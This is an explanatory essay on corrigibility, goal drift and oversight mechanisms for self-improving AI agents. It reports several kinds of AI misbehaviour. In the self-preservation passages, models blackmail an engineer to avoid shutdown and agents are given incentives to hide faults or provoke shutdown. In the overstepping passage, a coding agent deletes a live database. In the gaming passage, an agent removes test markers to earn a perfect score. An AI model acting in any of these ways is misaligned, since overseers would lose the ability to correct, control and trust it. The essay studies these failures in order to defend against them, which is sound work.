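Suppose a grower wants a greenhouse at 20 degrees, but someone has entered 24 into the controller. The greenhouse starts at 8 degrees, and each correction halves the remaining gap to 24:

| Corrections made | Temperature | Error the controller measures | Error that matters to the grower |
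|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 16 | 12 |
| 1 | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 20 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 22 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 23 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 23.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 |

Both errors fall over the first two corrections. A grower who checked at that point would find the temperature perfect and might conclude that the controller had the right target.

Let g be the target the controller holds, w the temperature the grower wants, and r the share of the gap that remains after each correction. After t corrections from a starting temperature x₀, the grower's error is

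$$x_t - w = (g - w) + r^t\,(x_0 - g)$$

A better controller has a smaller r, which shrinks only the last term. If each correction removed three quarters of the gap, the greenhouse would reach 20 degrees after one correction and 23 after two. The other term, g − w, would still be 4.

### Faster search with a wrong measure

In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao (2026) prove a similar result for agents that search for improvements to themselves. In their model, every member of a population chooses between two actions in each generation. Only one action succeeds each time, and it is the same one for everyone. Members who chose the other leave no offspring. If an action succeeds in 60% of generations, a family line grows fastest in the long run when 60% of its members choose it. A line whose members all chose the same action every time would die out the first time that action failed.

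Let p be the chance that an action succeeds and f the share of members who choose it. The growth that a line loses per generation, on a logarithmic scale, is

$$R_p(f) = p\,\ln\frac{p}{f} + (1-p)\,\ln\frac{1-p}{1-f}$$

This loss is zero only when f equals p. In the paper's numerical example, a change in the environment raises an action's success rate from 40% to 60%, while nearly everyone still behaves in the old way. Natural selection alone takes about 145 generations to remove 99% of the loss.

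Agents that search do much better. In each generation they produce variants of their behaviour, an evaluator picks the variant closest to its target, and learning closes part of the remaining gap. They need about 6 generations with one variant per generation, and about 4 with ten.

Lo and Zhao then give the evaluator a wrong target. By the evaluator's measure, the agents improve in the long run exactly as fast as they would with the right target, and extra variants still speed them up. But their true loss never disappears, even with more search. If the evaluator's target is 70%, for example, the agents pass 60%, settle near 70% and keep losing about 2% of their growth in every generation.

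The population as a whole can still recover, because the model includes a small second line that already behaves correctly and so reproduces faster. But recovery is slow. If that line starts as one member in 10,000, the model's formulas imply that it needs roughly 400 generations to become half the population. An evaluator's target of 62% is a smaller mistake and does less damage per generation, but it lasts much longer because the correct line then needs about 11,000 generations to reach half.

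This recovery is the most fragile part of the result because it requires somebody to be behaving correctly already, and there may be nobody if every developer relied on the same flawed test. In the model, the behaviour that spreads fastest is also the behaviour people intended. In practice, a chatbot that flatters its users may win customers from one that tells them the truth, and selection would then make flattery more common.

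Other assumptions limit how far the theorem applies to real agents. It assumes that every variant moves towards the evaluator's target, so search never makes an agent worse by its own measure. It also assumes that the target never changes and that nobody inspects it. The agents decide how many variants to try but cannot question whether the evaluator is right. The theorem therefore describes what follows from a wrong measure, but not how often measures are wrong or whether an agent might repair one.

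An agent may also tamper with the measurement, a possibility the model leaves out. Lo and Zhao cite the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system whose agents rewrite their own code. One descendant earned a perfect score on a test for made-up tool use by removing the markers the test used to detect it.

### The argument that near misses improve

In 2017 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that corrigible agents, which accept or assist people's attempts to correct them, would correct their own goals as well as their behaviour.

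Christiano begins with an agent that acts on its overseers' present preferences. They normally want it to be honest with them and to stop when they tell it to. The agent switches off because they want it to, so it needs no special mechanism to make it obey a shutdown command. If they are unhappy with how correctable it is, it has misjudged their preferences and, by its own standard, should correct the mistake.

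According to this argument, most agents would build successors that share their own preferences, including any distortions. An agent that serves its overseers would instead try to build successors that serve them better. It may have only a rough idea of what they want, but it would know that they want it to understand them more accurately. Many slightly wrong starting points would therefore lead towards the right goal, as a ball released anywhere in a bowl rolls to the bottom. Researchers call this set of starting points a basin of attraction.

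Christiano also thinks the necessary judgments are easy. Predicting that a person would object to being misled takes less skill than devising a good deception, and he expects more capable agents to predict it more reliably. If so, developers would see well in advance whether the approach works.

In the greenhouse, the controller would ask the grower about its target. If each answer halves the error in the target, the setting moves from 24 to 22, then 21, then 20.5. This improvement depends on the controller being built to ask and the answers reflecting what the grower wants. Without the answers, the controller has no information that distinguishes the intended 20 from 24.

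New flaws can also appear while the agent repairs old ones. Suppose each version repairs a share c of the flaws in its predecessor's goals, while training adds new flaws of size n. The total D then follows

$$D_{\text{next}} = (1-c)\,D + n$$

and settles at n/c. If n is 1, repairing 20% per version leaves a total of 5, and repairing 5% leaves 20. If c falls to zero, flaws accumulate without limit. A basin of attraction therefore needs a tendency to repair that survives training. The experiments by Shao and colleagues, in which ordinary work eroded agents' refusals, are a reason to doubt that it will survive unaided.

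Christiano accepts part of this, writing that a large enough drift would destroy corrigibility itself, and that an agent which learned to be corrigible could still fail in unfamiliar situations. Serving people's current preferences raises another problem, because a series of small changes, each of which the overseers approve, can end in a state they would have rejected at the start.

### Why capable agents might protect their goals

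In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a conference lecture, Omohundro (2009) predicts that sufficiently powerful systems will guard their present goals rather than correct them. An agent can judge a change to itself only by the goal it has now. It therefore has reason to adopt a more efficient algorithm, which would serve that goal for the rest of its existence, and to resist a new goal, which would make every later action serve something else. In his example, a book-loving agent that acquires the goal of burning books will work against everything it used to value, so it has a strong reason to prevent the change beforehand.

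This reasoning applies whether or not the goal is a good one. If the greenhouse controller could foresee that its target would be changed to 20 degrees, it would calculate that the change leads to a permanent error of 4 degrees and would rate the repair as damage. Goal protection would stop the accidental drift that affects today's agents, but it would also lock in any mistakes the designers had made. Omohundro thinks barriers would not work either, because an intelligent system would treat them as problems to solve.

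He allows some exceptions, including an agent whose goal refers to its own goal. He calls this case "very obscure" and thinks probably no one would want to design such an agent. Christiano replies that this case will be typical of powerful AI, since overseers have preferences about whether an agent protects its goals. Much of their disagreement is about whether developers can reliably build such agents.

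The argument also assumes an agent that has a definite goal and plans far enough ahead to defend it. Current language-model agents fit that description poorly. In the simulated investment fund, some drifted from an assigned goal under mild pressure, and others kept pursuing an old goal after a supervisor replaced it.

### Why accepting correction does not come free

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, examine whether a designer can make a goal-pursuing agent willing to accept correction. They consider an agent that maximises one score and learns that its programmers meant it to maximise another. Learning this gives the agent no reason to switch, but it does give it a reason to make the programmers believe that nothing is wrong.

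Penalties for deception do not remove this incentive. An agent that loses points for deceiving people still gains by influencing them in ways that the designers' definition of deception does not cover. Soares and colleagues compare such penalties to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster to stop it burning bread. They want a system that never has the incentive.

A shutdown button illustrates the problem. Rewarding an agent for shutting down when someone presses the button can give it a reason to prevent or provoke the press, depending on the size of the reward. Suppose an agent expects 10 points from finishing its work, and its programmers have a 50% chance of pressing the button. For 1 point of effort, the agent can hide a fault and cut that chance to 10%, or misbehave and raise it to 90%.

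| Reward for shutting down | Leave the programmers alone | Hide the fault | Provoke a shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 16 | 13 | 9.7 | 15.3 |

If the reward for being shut down is too low, the agent hides its faults, and if it is too high, the agent misbehaves so that people will shut it down. The agent leaves the decision to people only when the reward is close to the value it expects from continuing to work. That value changes as the agent operates, so Soares and colleagues analyse a correction that continually adjusts the reward to match. The agent then expects the same total whether or not anyone presses the shutdown button.

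This removes the simple incentives in the table but creates others. Before the button is pressed, the agent behaves as if nobody will ever press it, so it won't make even a small sacrifice to ensure that the programs it builds, or later versions of its own code, also obey the button. This is a serious failure in a system that keeps rewriting itself, because any routine improvement can remove the safeguard.

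The agent can also gain by arranging for the button to be pressed when it is unlucky. Suppose it receives 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so it expects 5. If it builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, the button goes unpressed only on heads. The adjustment then gives it 10 points for a shutdown as well, so its expected total doubles to 10.

Soares and colleagues conclude that none of the proposals they examined solves the shutdown problem. Their analysis covers agents that maximise an explicit score, so it does not prove that a trained language model must resist correction. But it shows that Christiano's agent would need more than ordinary goal pursuit and an off switch. The agent's concern for what people want would have to govern everything else it does, including how it modifies itself.

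### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, found a condition under which a goal-directed agent does have a reason to accept correction. Their robot tries to maximise value for a human but is unsure what the human values. It is considering an action worth U to her, where U may be negative. It can act at once and bypass her, propose the action and wait for her answer, or switch itself off. The value to the human is:

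| Robot's choice | She switches it off | She lets it proceed |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Propose the action and wait | 0 | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the robot thinks the action has an 80% chance of being worth 10 and a 20% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. If the human always judges correctly, waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, because she permits the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad. The robot gains by leaving the switch alone because it learns from her decision whether the action is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse than the alternatives when the human is perfectly rational.

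That proof does not cover human mistakes, which they treat separately. They give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to offer the passenger an off switch. Their game also has no clock. Delay is easy to add by supposing that a late answer leaves the robot having done nothing, which is worth 0. With the same figures, acting at once is still worth 4, and waiting is worth:

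| The human's answer | Value of waiting |
|---|---|
| Always right and always in time | 8 |
| Wrong in 10% of cases | 6.8 |
| Wrong in 40% of cases | 3.2 |
| Always right, but in time in only 40% of cases | 3.2 |
| Always right, but in time in only 20% of cases | 1.6 |

When the human responds in time in fewer than half of cases, a robot that cares only about helping her does better to bypass her. Even with flawless values, it therefore loses its reason to defer in the fast emergencies that are used to justify autonomy.

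Confidence has the same effect. If the robot is 98% sure that the action is good, acting at once is worth 9.4, and a human error rate of 4% is enough to make waiting the worse choice. For beliefs that follow a bell curve, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues express the advantage of waiting as

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,E\!\left[\frac{d\pi}{dU}\right] - |\mu|\,\Pr(C)$$

Here μ is the action's expected value and σ² measures the robot's uncertainty about that value. The term in square brackets is how strongly π, the chance that the human permits the action, rises with the action's true value. Pr(C) is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. An agent that learns from experience usually becomes more certain, which reduces σ² and therefore its reason to defer. If it has been learning from a proxy, it may become certain of an incorrect value.

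Later work reaches similar conclusions. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human's rationality is limited, a robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain. But *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that a robot which is too uncertain defers so readily that it is too inefficient to be useful.

The agent also has to be uncertain about whatever its designers actually got wrong. Soares and colleagues describe an agent whose programmers told it to maximise people's inner satisfaction. It may be unsure whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and study the question carefully, while still resisting anyone who tries to stop it from drugging people. Christiano has a related worry about agents that defer to a person only because deferring helps them learn that person's values. If such an agent's method of inferring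 those values is slightly wrong, the agent and the person can end up as adversaries.

The game leaves out the useful option of acting at once while keeping the switch working. Suppose the human answers late but can still undo three quarters of the harm from a bad action. Acting is now worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 7, more than acting beyond her reach. An agent can therefore have good reason both to act without waiting for permission and to preserve the human's ability to reverse the action.

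### How far alignment training carries over

Christiano's argument needs an agent that stays helpful in situations its training never covered. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., May 2026) reports directly relevant experiments on why older Claude models sometimes misbehaved in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

Such behaviour looks like the self-protection that Omohundro predicted, but Kutasov and colleagues favour an explanation based on training. Claude 4's safety training was almost all ordinary chat, and it did not carry over to situations where the model used tools. They suspect that the model then treated the dilemma as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in fiction often do. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude.

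The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations much like those in the tests, but this reduced its misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the values behind the decision, misbehaviour fell to about 3%, and it fell to about 1% with nearly three times as much of this data.

The same improvement came from one twenty-eighth as much data of a different kind, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave thoughtful advice. The model trained on these conversations also did best in a broader assessment of its behaviour. In another experiment, training on documents about Anthropic's constitution for Claude and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Such improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning.

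These results support the view that a model can learn principles that guide it in new situations. They also include a clear case of a system approaching the wrong target. Training on examples that resembled the tests improved test scores but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included such examples, had a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations very unlike its training it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

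Part of the successful method was a form of self-correction. Claude Sonnet 4 drafted the advice and then rewrote each conversation to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without the rewriting step, the trained model misbehaved in 19% of cases instead of about 1%. So a model with imperfect behaviour produced training material that made it behave better, much as Christiano's argument requires. But people wrote the standard it worked from and checked the results with tests that the model did not control.

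Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes a similar division of labour. Claude devised ways to repair alignment failures in other models, a monitoring agent read every method before it ran, and the final assessment included tests that Claude had not seen during its research.

A model's starting point can also change where a correction leads. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their intended behaviour before the usual alignment training. Models that then received identical alignment training could adopt different values, depending on which documents they had seen. If there is a basin of attraction, the same training does not lead every model to the same values.

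In December 2026, Anthropic's own researchers were still cautious about alignment training. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that it "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a research team's general judgment rather than a measured rate, but the team has unusually close access to the models. Lindsey adds that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which makes a wrong goal harder to spot in what it writes.

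The 2026 evidence favours a modest version of Christiano's view. Models can help to improve their own alignment, and some of that improvement extends well beyond the training examples. No experiment here shows a model returning to the intended goal without people who supplied the standard and checked the outcome in other settings. Omohundro's prediction has not been fairly tested either, because the models in the shutdown cases could have been imitating fiction.

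### Why Claude's constitution protects oversight

In the constitution it published in January 2026 for its general-access Claude models, Anthropic says that Claude should generally put safety ahead of its other ethical commitments when aims conflict. Safety here means not undermining appropriate human oversight during the present phase of AI development. Anthropic gives safety this priority because current models may hold mistaken beliefs or flawed values.

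Keeping people in control can make sense even when a model probably has good values. Suppose that human control causes a loss of 10 if the model's values are sound, because people sometimes stop it wrongly, and prevents a loss of 1,000 if its values are flawed. Oversight is then worthwhile if the chance of flawed values is above about 1%. As methods for checking a model's values improve, that chance may fall far enough to justify more independence, which is a reason to make the priority on oversight temporary.

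The model is badly placed to decide when that point has come, because a model with flawed values may be just as confident as one with sound values. In the off-switch game, confidence removes the reason to defer. If the model gives oversight firm priority, its deference doesn't depend on its own estimate of how reliable it is or how often people err.

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* quotes Anthropic's hope, stated in the constitution, that Claude will reach a "reflective equilibrium", in which it endorses its core values after careful thought. If Claude comes to disagree with them, Anthropic writes, "we want to know about it". If Claude reports a disagreement, people learn of a possible mistake, theirs or the model's, before the model acts on it. This supplies the outside answers the greenhouse controller needed to correct its target.

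An agent can also protect oversight without asking permission for every action, since it can act at once and still keep an accurate record and leave its off switch working. But Claude learns this priority through training, so the poor generalisation that Lindsey describes could affect it like any other value. An instruction to respect oversight is therefore least reliable in the situations that differ most from those in which developers tested it.

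## Limits that keep fast adaptation in check

Limits enforced by separate software do not depend on what an agent has learned. People can set these limits before an emergency, while they have time to think. They can decide which actions the agent may take alone, how often it may take them, how much it may change itself, and when it must stop for a test.

### Action envelopes

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes action envelopes for security software that has to act faster than people can approve its actions. An accountable person lists a class of actions and the bounds on each, and the software may take those actions at any speed within the bounds while people audit a sample afterwards. Any other action requires prior approval and is prohibited if there is no time to get it.

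An action belongs in the envelope if the organisation can undo it soon enough. Ghanem also considers how much harm a mistake would do, whether the time available is shorter than a competent review, whether an independent check exists, and whether an attacker could manipulate the information behind the action. Applied to typical security work, the criteria give:

| Action | Most freedom the software may have |
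|---|---|
| Ranking alerts and merging duplicates | Full autonomy |
| Blocking a network address, with automatic expiry | Autonomy inside the envelope |
| Disconnecting a production server | Inside the envelope if automatic restoration exists and works in tests, otherwise approval each time |
| Attacking a live system to test it | Approval each time |
| Retraining the model that detects intrusions | Sign-off by the accountable owner, then approval each time |
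| Changing the envelope | None |

The software can therefore respond in milliseconds without being free to rewrite its own method of detection.

The detailed rule is looser than the principle behind it, because when time is short it also allows irreversible actions if an independent check exists. A second language model may be a poor check, since models trained on similar data tend to miss the same flaws. Suppose one model writes flawed code 10% of the time and a second model misses 10% of flaws in general. If their errors were independent, 1% of the code would be flawed and still pass. If the second model misses half of the first model's flaws, that figure rises to 5%. Ghanem proposes measuring the ratio of the second rate to the first, here 5, and prefers proofs and fixed tests to a second model wherever they exist.

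A 2025 incident supports the emphasis on reversibility. A coding agent deleted a company's live database despite instructions to freeze changes, but the company recovered the data from a saved copy. The vendor then separated development data from live data and added a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. However, Ghanem reports no experiment. One untested prediction is that when there are very many actions, auditing a sample of those inside an envelope catches more mistakes than approving every one. Approval fatigue makes this plausible, and researchers could test it by planting known mistakes.

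Envelopes fail when someone misjudges which actions are reversible. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* counts payments, deletions and sent messages as irreversible, and treats actions through outside services as reversible only under certain conditions. A reversible action can also have lasting effects. A technician can reconnect a hospital's records system in seconds, but that does not help a patient who was treated without the records an hour earlier.

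### Rate limits and rollback

Harmless actions can add up to a disaster. Isolating one laptop does little damage, while isolating every laptop closes the company. A rate limit combined with automatic expiry caps the total:

$$\text{most actions in force at once} = \text{rate} \times \text{duration}$$

If software may isolate 20 laptops an hour, and each isolation ends after two hours unless an analyst renews it, the software can keep at most 40 laptops offline at a time without an analyst's renewal, even if its assessment is badly wrong. AWS's new limit on how much capacity a load balancer can remove works on the same principle.

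The limit also blocks correct actions. Against a worm as fast as SQL Slammer, the software would use up its allowance in under a minute. An attacker could also exhaust the allowance with false alarms before the real attack. And the limit has to cover all agents together, because ten agents with separate allowances could take 400 laptops offline.

Rollback limits how long a bad change lasts. Engineers save a copy of the system before each change, practise restoring it, and choose in advance which measurements will trigger a return to it. Rollback cannot undo an email already sent or a payment already made. It also fails if the saved copy already contains the fault. If a company keeps daily copies for 14 days but notices drift only after 30, every copy has drifted. The company therefore has to keep copies for longer than drift is likely to go unnoticed. For a self-evolving agent, each copy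 must include the memory, tools and workflow as well as the weights, or a bad note left in memory will bring the fault back.

### A simple controller in reserve

Run-time assurance, which LeClair and colleagues tested in a small aircraft, intervenes before a system crosses a safety boundary. Its standard form is the Simplex architecture, which *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes as having three parts: a high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe, a simple controller for dangerous situations, and a monitor that switches control between them. Engineers originally proposed Simplex for trying out new controllers on safety-critical systems and for safely updating control software while it runs.

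Run-time assurance is well suited to controllers that learn because it restricts the learning part's authority without requiring proof that the part is safe. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that tests before release cannot anticipate everything a learning system will meet.

Suppose a learning controller drives a warehouse robot at 2 metres per second, and the simple controller can brake at 1 metre per second squared. The robot needs v²/2a, or 2 metres, to stop. If the monitor checks every tenth of a second, the robot travels another 0.2 metres between checks, so the monitor must hand over control when an obstacle is 2.2 metres away. The learning controller may steer without restriction at greater distances. If engineers can guarantee only half that braking on a wet floor, the handover distance increases to 4.2 metres, and the simple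 controller would be in control most of the time in a narrow aisle.

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) address this loss of freedom in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*. The loss depends on how tightly engineers can certify the region in which the backup works. The team's Simplex system kept a mobile robot safe both when they injected faults and when the main controller had learned by imitation.

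The backup should be a different kind of system from the controller it replaces. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) warns that duplicate learned components can share design faults. *GURU* (2026) cites similar experience with digital controls in nuclear plants, where the main concern is a software fault present in every identical copy.

If the agent changes itself, does the safety argument still hold? Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, prove that it can. The monitor has to work out a set of actions that are all safe, without relying on anything the agent reports, and the agent must have no way to act outside that set. The chance that the system ever breaks its safety rule then satisfies

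$$P(\text{violation}) \le \Gamma + \sum_t \varepsilon_t + \eta$$

Γ is the chance that the monitor's estimate of the situation is ever wrong, ε is the chance of an error at step t in working out the permitted set, and η is the chance that the original safety proof fails. A fixed calculation can bring ε to zero. In that case, if Γ and η are each 0.1%, the risk over the whole run is at most 0.2%. None of these terms involves the agent, so engineers can retrain or replace it, even during a run, without repeating the proof. A worse agent gets less done because the monitor hands control to the backup more often.

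The common shortcut of testing each proposed action separately breaks this guarantee. Suppose the monitor wrongly passes 5% of unsafe actions and its errors are independent. If an agent proposes another unsafe action after every rejection, the probability that one gets through within k attempts is 1 − 0.95ᵏ, which is 40% for ten attempts and 92% for fifty. This can happen without the agent intending any harm, because many agents normally retry after a rejection. Wan and colleagues also warn against skipping the check when an agent reports high confidence, because an agent that always did so would never be checked.

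*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that most monitors of this kind check only for immediate dangers such as collisions. A car can avoid every collision and still not have enough charge to finish its journey. For language-model agents, a monitor can enforce a spending limit or block access to a folder, but no known equation defines when a summary becomes misleading.

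### Parts that may learn and parts that may not

A monitor limits what an agent does, and people can also limit what it may change about itself. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes a readable specification for an application built from agents. It lists the agents, tools, data sources and human approval points, the permitted connections among them, and the ways the application may rearrange itself. Software outside the agents enforces the specification. For example, a customer-service application might be allowed to add a second search agent but not to connect any new agent to the refund system.

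A prototype demonstrates some of the proposal's mechanisms, so it is feasible, but there is no evidence yet of how much harm it prevents. It also leaves a gap, because Luo and Leon-Garcia allow prompts, skills and memory to count as an agent's internal configuration. An agent that already handles refunds could learn from its ratings to grant needless ones, as in Shao and colleagues' simulation, without changing any connection in the specification.

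The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests a similar separation within the model, with stable parts that hold safe behaviour and other parts that learn. Engineers can attempt this by freezing the original weights and adding a new module for each task. *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) explains that this protects old knowledge well but can reduce how much learning one task helps with another. Separate modules also make rollback easier, because engineers can remove them.

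However, freezing a model's weights does not guarantee that its behaviour will stay the same, because its output depends on both the frozen weights and the new module. The experiments below all trained adapters, which are small sets of added weights, and ordinary training still made the models less safe.

### Preserving safety during continued training

In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained two small models on three harmless tasks in turn: writing code, summarising German text and answering science questions. The share of harmful requests that Llama-3-8B carried out rose from 5.8% to 33.5% on average across all six task orders. Depending on the order, the final share ranged from 19.6% to 52.1%.

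They then compared two remedies, both using 500 stored examples mixed in with each task's 5,000. In one, called replay, the model practised refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. In the other, it learned to reproduce the original model's outputs on the same examples. The results, averaged over three of the orders, were:

| Version | Mistral-7B: harmful requests carried out | Mistral-7B: harmless requests refused | Llama-3-8B: harmful requests carried out | Llama-3-8B: harmless requests refused |
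|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 52.1% | 4.8% | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| Ordinary training | 69.6% | 2.8% | 38.3% | 3.5% |
| Replay | 1.0% | 28.0% | 1.2% | 24.9% |
| Matching the original's outputs | 46.7% | 7.9% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Both remedies | 7.1% | 17.3% | 1.4% | 10.5% |

Replay made the models safer than they had been at the start, but also much less helpful. On a harder set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, Mistral's refusal rate rose from 13.0% to 66.4%. Scores on the three training tasks barely differed between methods, so a developer who looked only at those would have missed both the loss of safety and the needless refusals. A limit that keeps a system close to its tested version also keeps that version's faults. Matching the original's outputs worked well for Llama, which had been fairly safe to begin with, but for Mistral it mostly preserved a model that carried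 out about half of harmful requests.

Another approach is to restrict the updates themselves. Limiting their size alone is not enough, because Yu and colleagues show that the damage also depends on their direction. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *SafeAnchor*, use 500 examples to find the directions in which a change most affects safe behaviour, and remove that part of each update:

$$\tilde g = g - VV^{\top} g$$

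Here g is the update needed for the new task, and V contains the protected directions. If safety depends only on the first of two settings, an update of (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). Guo and colleagues relax the restriction where safety seems less concentrated. After each subject, they test the model on 200 harmful requests, and if its refusal rate has fallen by more than 5% from the original, they give it a short round of repair training.

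In a test of SafeAnchor, Llama-2-7B was trained on medicine, then law, then code. Its safety score, which combines refusals, truthfulness and lack of bias, fell from 91.4 to 43.6 with ordinary training and to 85.2 with SafeAnchor. Performance on the new subjects was almost the same, at 62.7 and 61.4. After two more subjects, the safety scores were 24.9 and 81.6. SafeAnchor slows the loss to about two points per subject but doesn't stop it. Its retest may miss some of the remaining loss because it counts only refusals, so truthfulness could decline without triggering a repair.

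Developers can also choose what a model learns from. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, calculated how strongly each training example would change the model and trained only on the 20% nearest the middle of that range. Averaged over four stages of training, harmful requests succeeded against Qwen2.5-7B 36.7% of the time with ordinary training and 10.2% with this selection. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rates were 44.2% and 18.3%. Capping the size of each update instead left Qwen's rate at 31.2%. The most damaging examples were often harmless questions with very short answers, which clash with the long replies the model normally gives. The method needs no stored safety examples but requires about 50% more computing.

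All these models are small, at 4 to 9 billion weights, and the researchers chose the tasks. The results show that several methods can greatly reduce the erosion of safety, but they don't show how those methods would perform over thousands of updates from real users.

### Retesting once behaviour has moved

A drift bound requires a released system to stay within a set distance of the version that passed its tests, and triggers a new test if the system moves further. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes such bounds alongside logs of what a model has learned since release, but says none of these measures is fully developed. Whoever sets a bound has to choose which version to compare with, which distance to measure and how precisely to measure it.

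Each update should be compared with the version that people originally approved. If each update may lose 5% of the refusals that remained after the previous one, ten updates can leave only about 60% of the original refusals (0.95¹⁰) without any update exceeding the limit. Guo and colleagues avoid this by always comparing with the original refusal rate.

Distance is harder to define. The Initiative suggests monitoring the internal mechanisms that produce refusals, which might reveal decay before it shows in behaviour. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's results give reason for caution. They measured how closely each trained model's internal direction for refusal matched the original's, on a scale where 1 means identical. Mistral scored 0.737 after ordinary training and 0.718 after replay, so by this measure the two versions had moved about equally far. But the version given ordinary training carried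 out 69.6% of harmful requests, compared with 1.0% for the version trained with replay.

Behavioural tests can miss small changes in a model. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes how to measure a test's sensitivity. The tester first compares two samples from the same unchanged model, which should show no difference, and then trains models on known amounts of harmful material to see how small a shift the test can detect. A tester who finds no drift also reports how large a change the test could have missed. With 30 questions in six wordings each, Kaplan could reliably detect shifts of a few percentage points.

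A limit on how much a model's behavior may change can be tighter than the test can measure. Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests. After every update, a system tests it on a new random set of 200 requests and raises an alarm if refusals have fallen by five percentage points or more since the last test. Even if the model's refusal rate never changes, about one in 20 updates will trigger a false alarm. Using 2,000 requests in each set would almost eliminate these false alarms.

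Kaplan also found that reasoning before answering can hide drift. When Qwen3.5-9B reasoned first, it behaved no worse after training on medical advice that was up to three-quarters harmful than after training on correct advice. With reasoning switched off, its behaviour worsened steadily as the harmful share grew. Operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save money, so a retest should cover the model with reasoning on and off.

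### How often people should review

Automatic tests measure only what someone chose to test, so a person should also review the system from time to time. A simple model suggests how often. Suppose a review costs R and returns the system to its intended state, while each update adds d to the running loss, meaning the loss per update from then on. Just before a review after N updates the running loss is about dN, so on average it is half of that. The total cost per update is about

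$$C(N) = \frac{R}{N} + \frac{dN}{2}$$

Frequent reviews make the first term large, and rare ones make the second term large. The sum is smallest where the two are equal:

$$N = \sqrt{\frac{2R}{d}}$$

With R = 100 and d = 0.02, the best interval is 100 updates, at a cost of 2 per update. Reviewing every 50 or every 200 updates costs 2.5, so a rough estimate of the best interval is good enough, but reviewing every 10 or every 1,000 costs 10.1. If drift becomes four times as fast, the best interval halves. An agent that updates itself once a day takes more than three months to make 100 updates, while one that updates every minute takes less than two hours, and people may have to slow its updates to keep up with the reviews.

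These illustrative figures assume steady drift. If successive changes push in the same direction, the loss can grow with the square of their number, as in Yu and colleagues' approximation. If that curve reaches the same loss after 100 updates, the best review interval is only slightly shorter, at about 91 updates, but the overall penalty for reviewing every 200 updates is 3.2 instead of 2.5.

Sudden drift is more dangerous. Bach and colleagues describe earlier research in which a model stayed safe as its weights changed, until its safety suddenly collapsed at a boundary. Suppose each update has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a collapse that loses 200 per update until someone notices. The average loss from collapses is then dN/2 with the same d of 0.02, so the formula again gives a review every 100 updates. But about 99 in 100 reviews would find nothing, which would tempt a manager to cut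 them. When a review did find a collapse, the loss would already be 10,000 on average and could be as high as 20,000.

An automatic test after every update suits this case better. If the test adds a loss of 0.1 and catches the collapse at once, the total loss is about 0.12 per update instead of 2. If a single bad update could do irreversible damage, the test has to run before the update takes effect.

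### Approving changes in advance by law

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already approves some changes to medical devices before companies make them. A company that significantly changes a device normally has to apply again. Since December 2022, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. Changes that follow the plan need no new application.

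In guidance for AI software finalised in December 2024, the FDA asks for a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. A company whose software flags strokes on brain scans might plan to retrain it for new scanners and release an update only if the updated software still finds 95% of strokes in a fixed set of scans. The plan would not cover extending the software to tumours.

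The company could run into the retry problem that Wan and colleagues describe. If it retrains the software many times and checks each attempt against the same scans, a poor version may eventually pass by luck. Fresh test scans for each release would reduce that risk.

The European Union's AI Act has a similar rule for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring. Under Article 43, a substantial modification requires a new assessment of whether the system complies with the law. For systems that keep learning after release, changes do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment.

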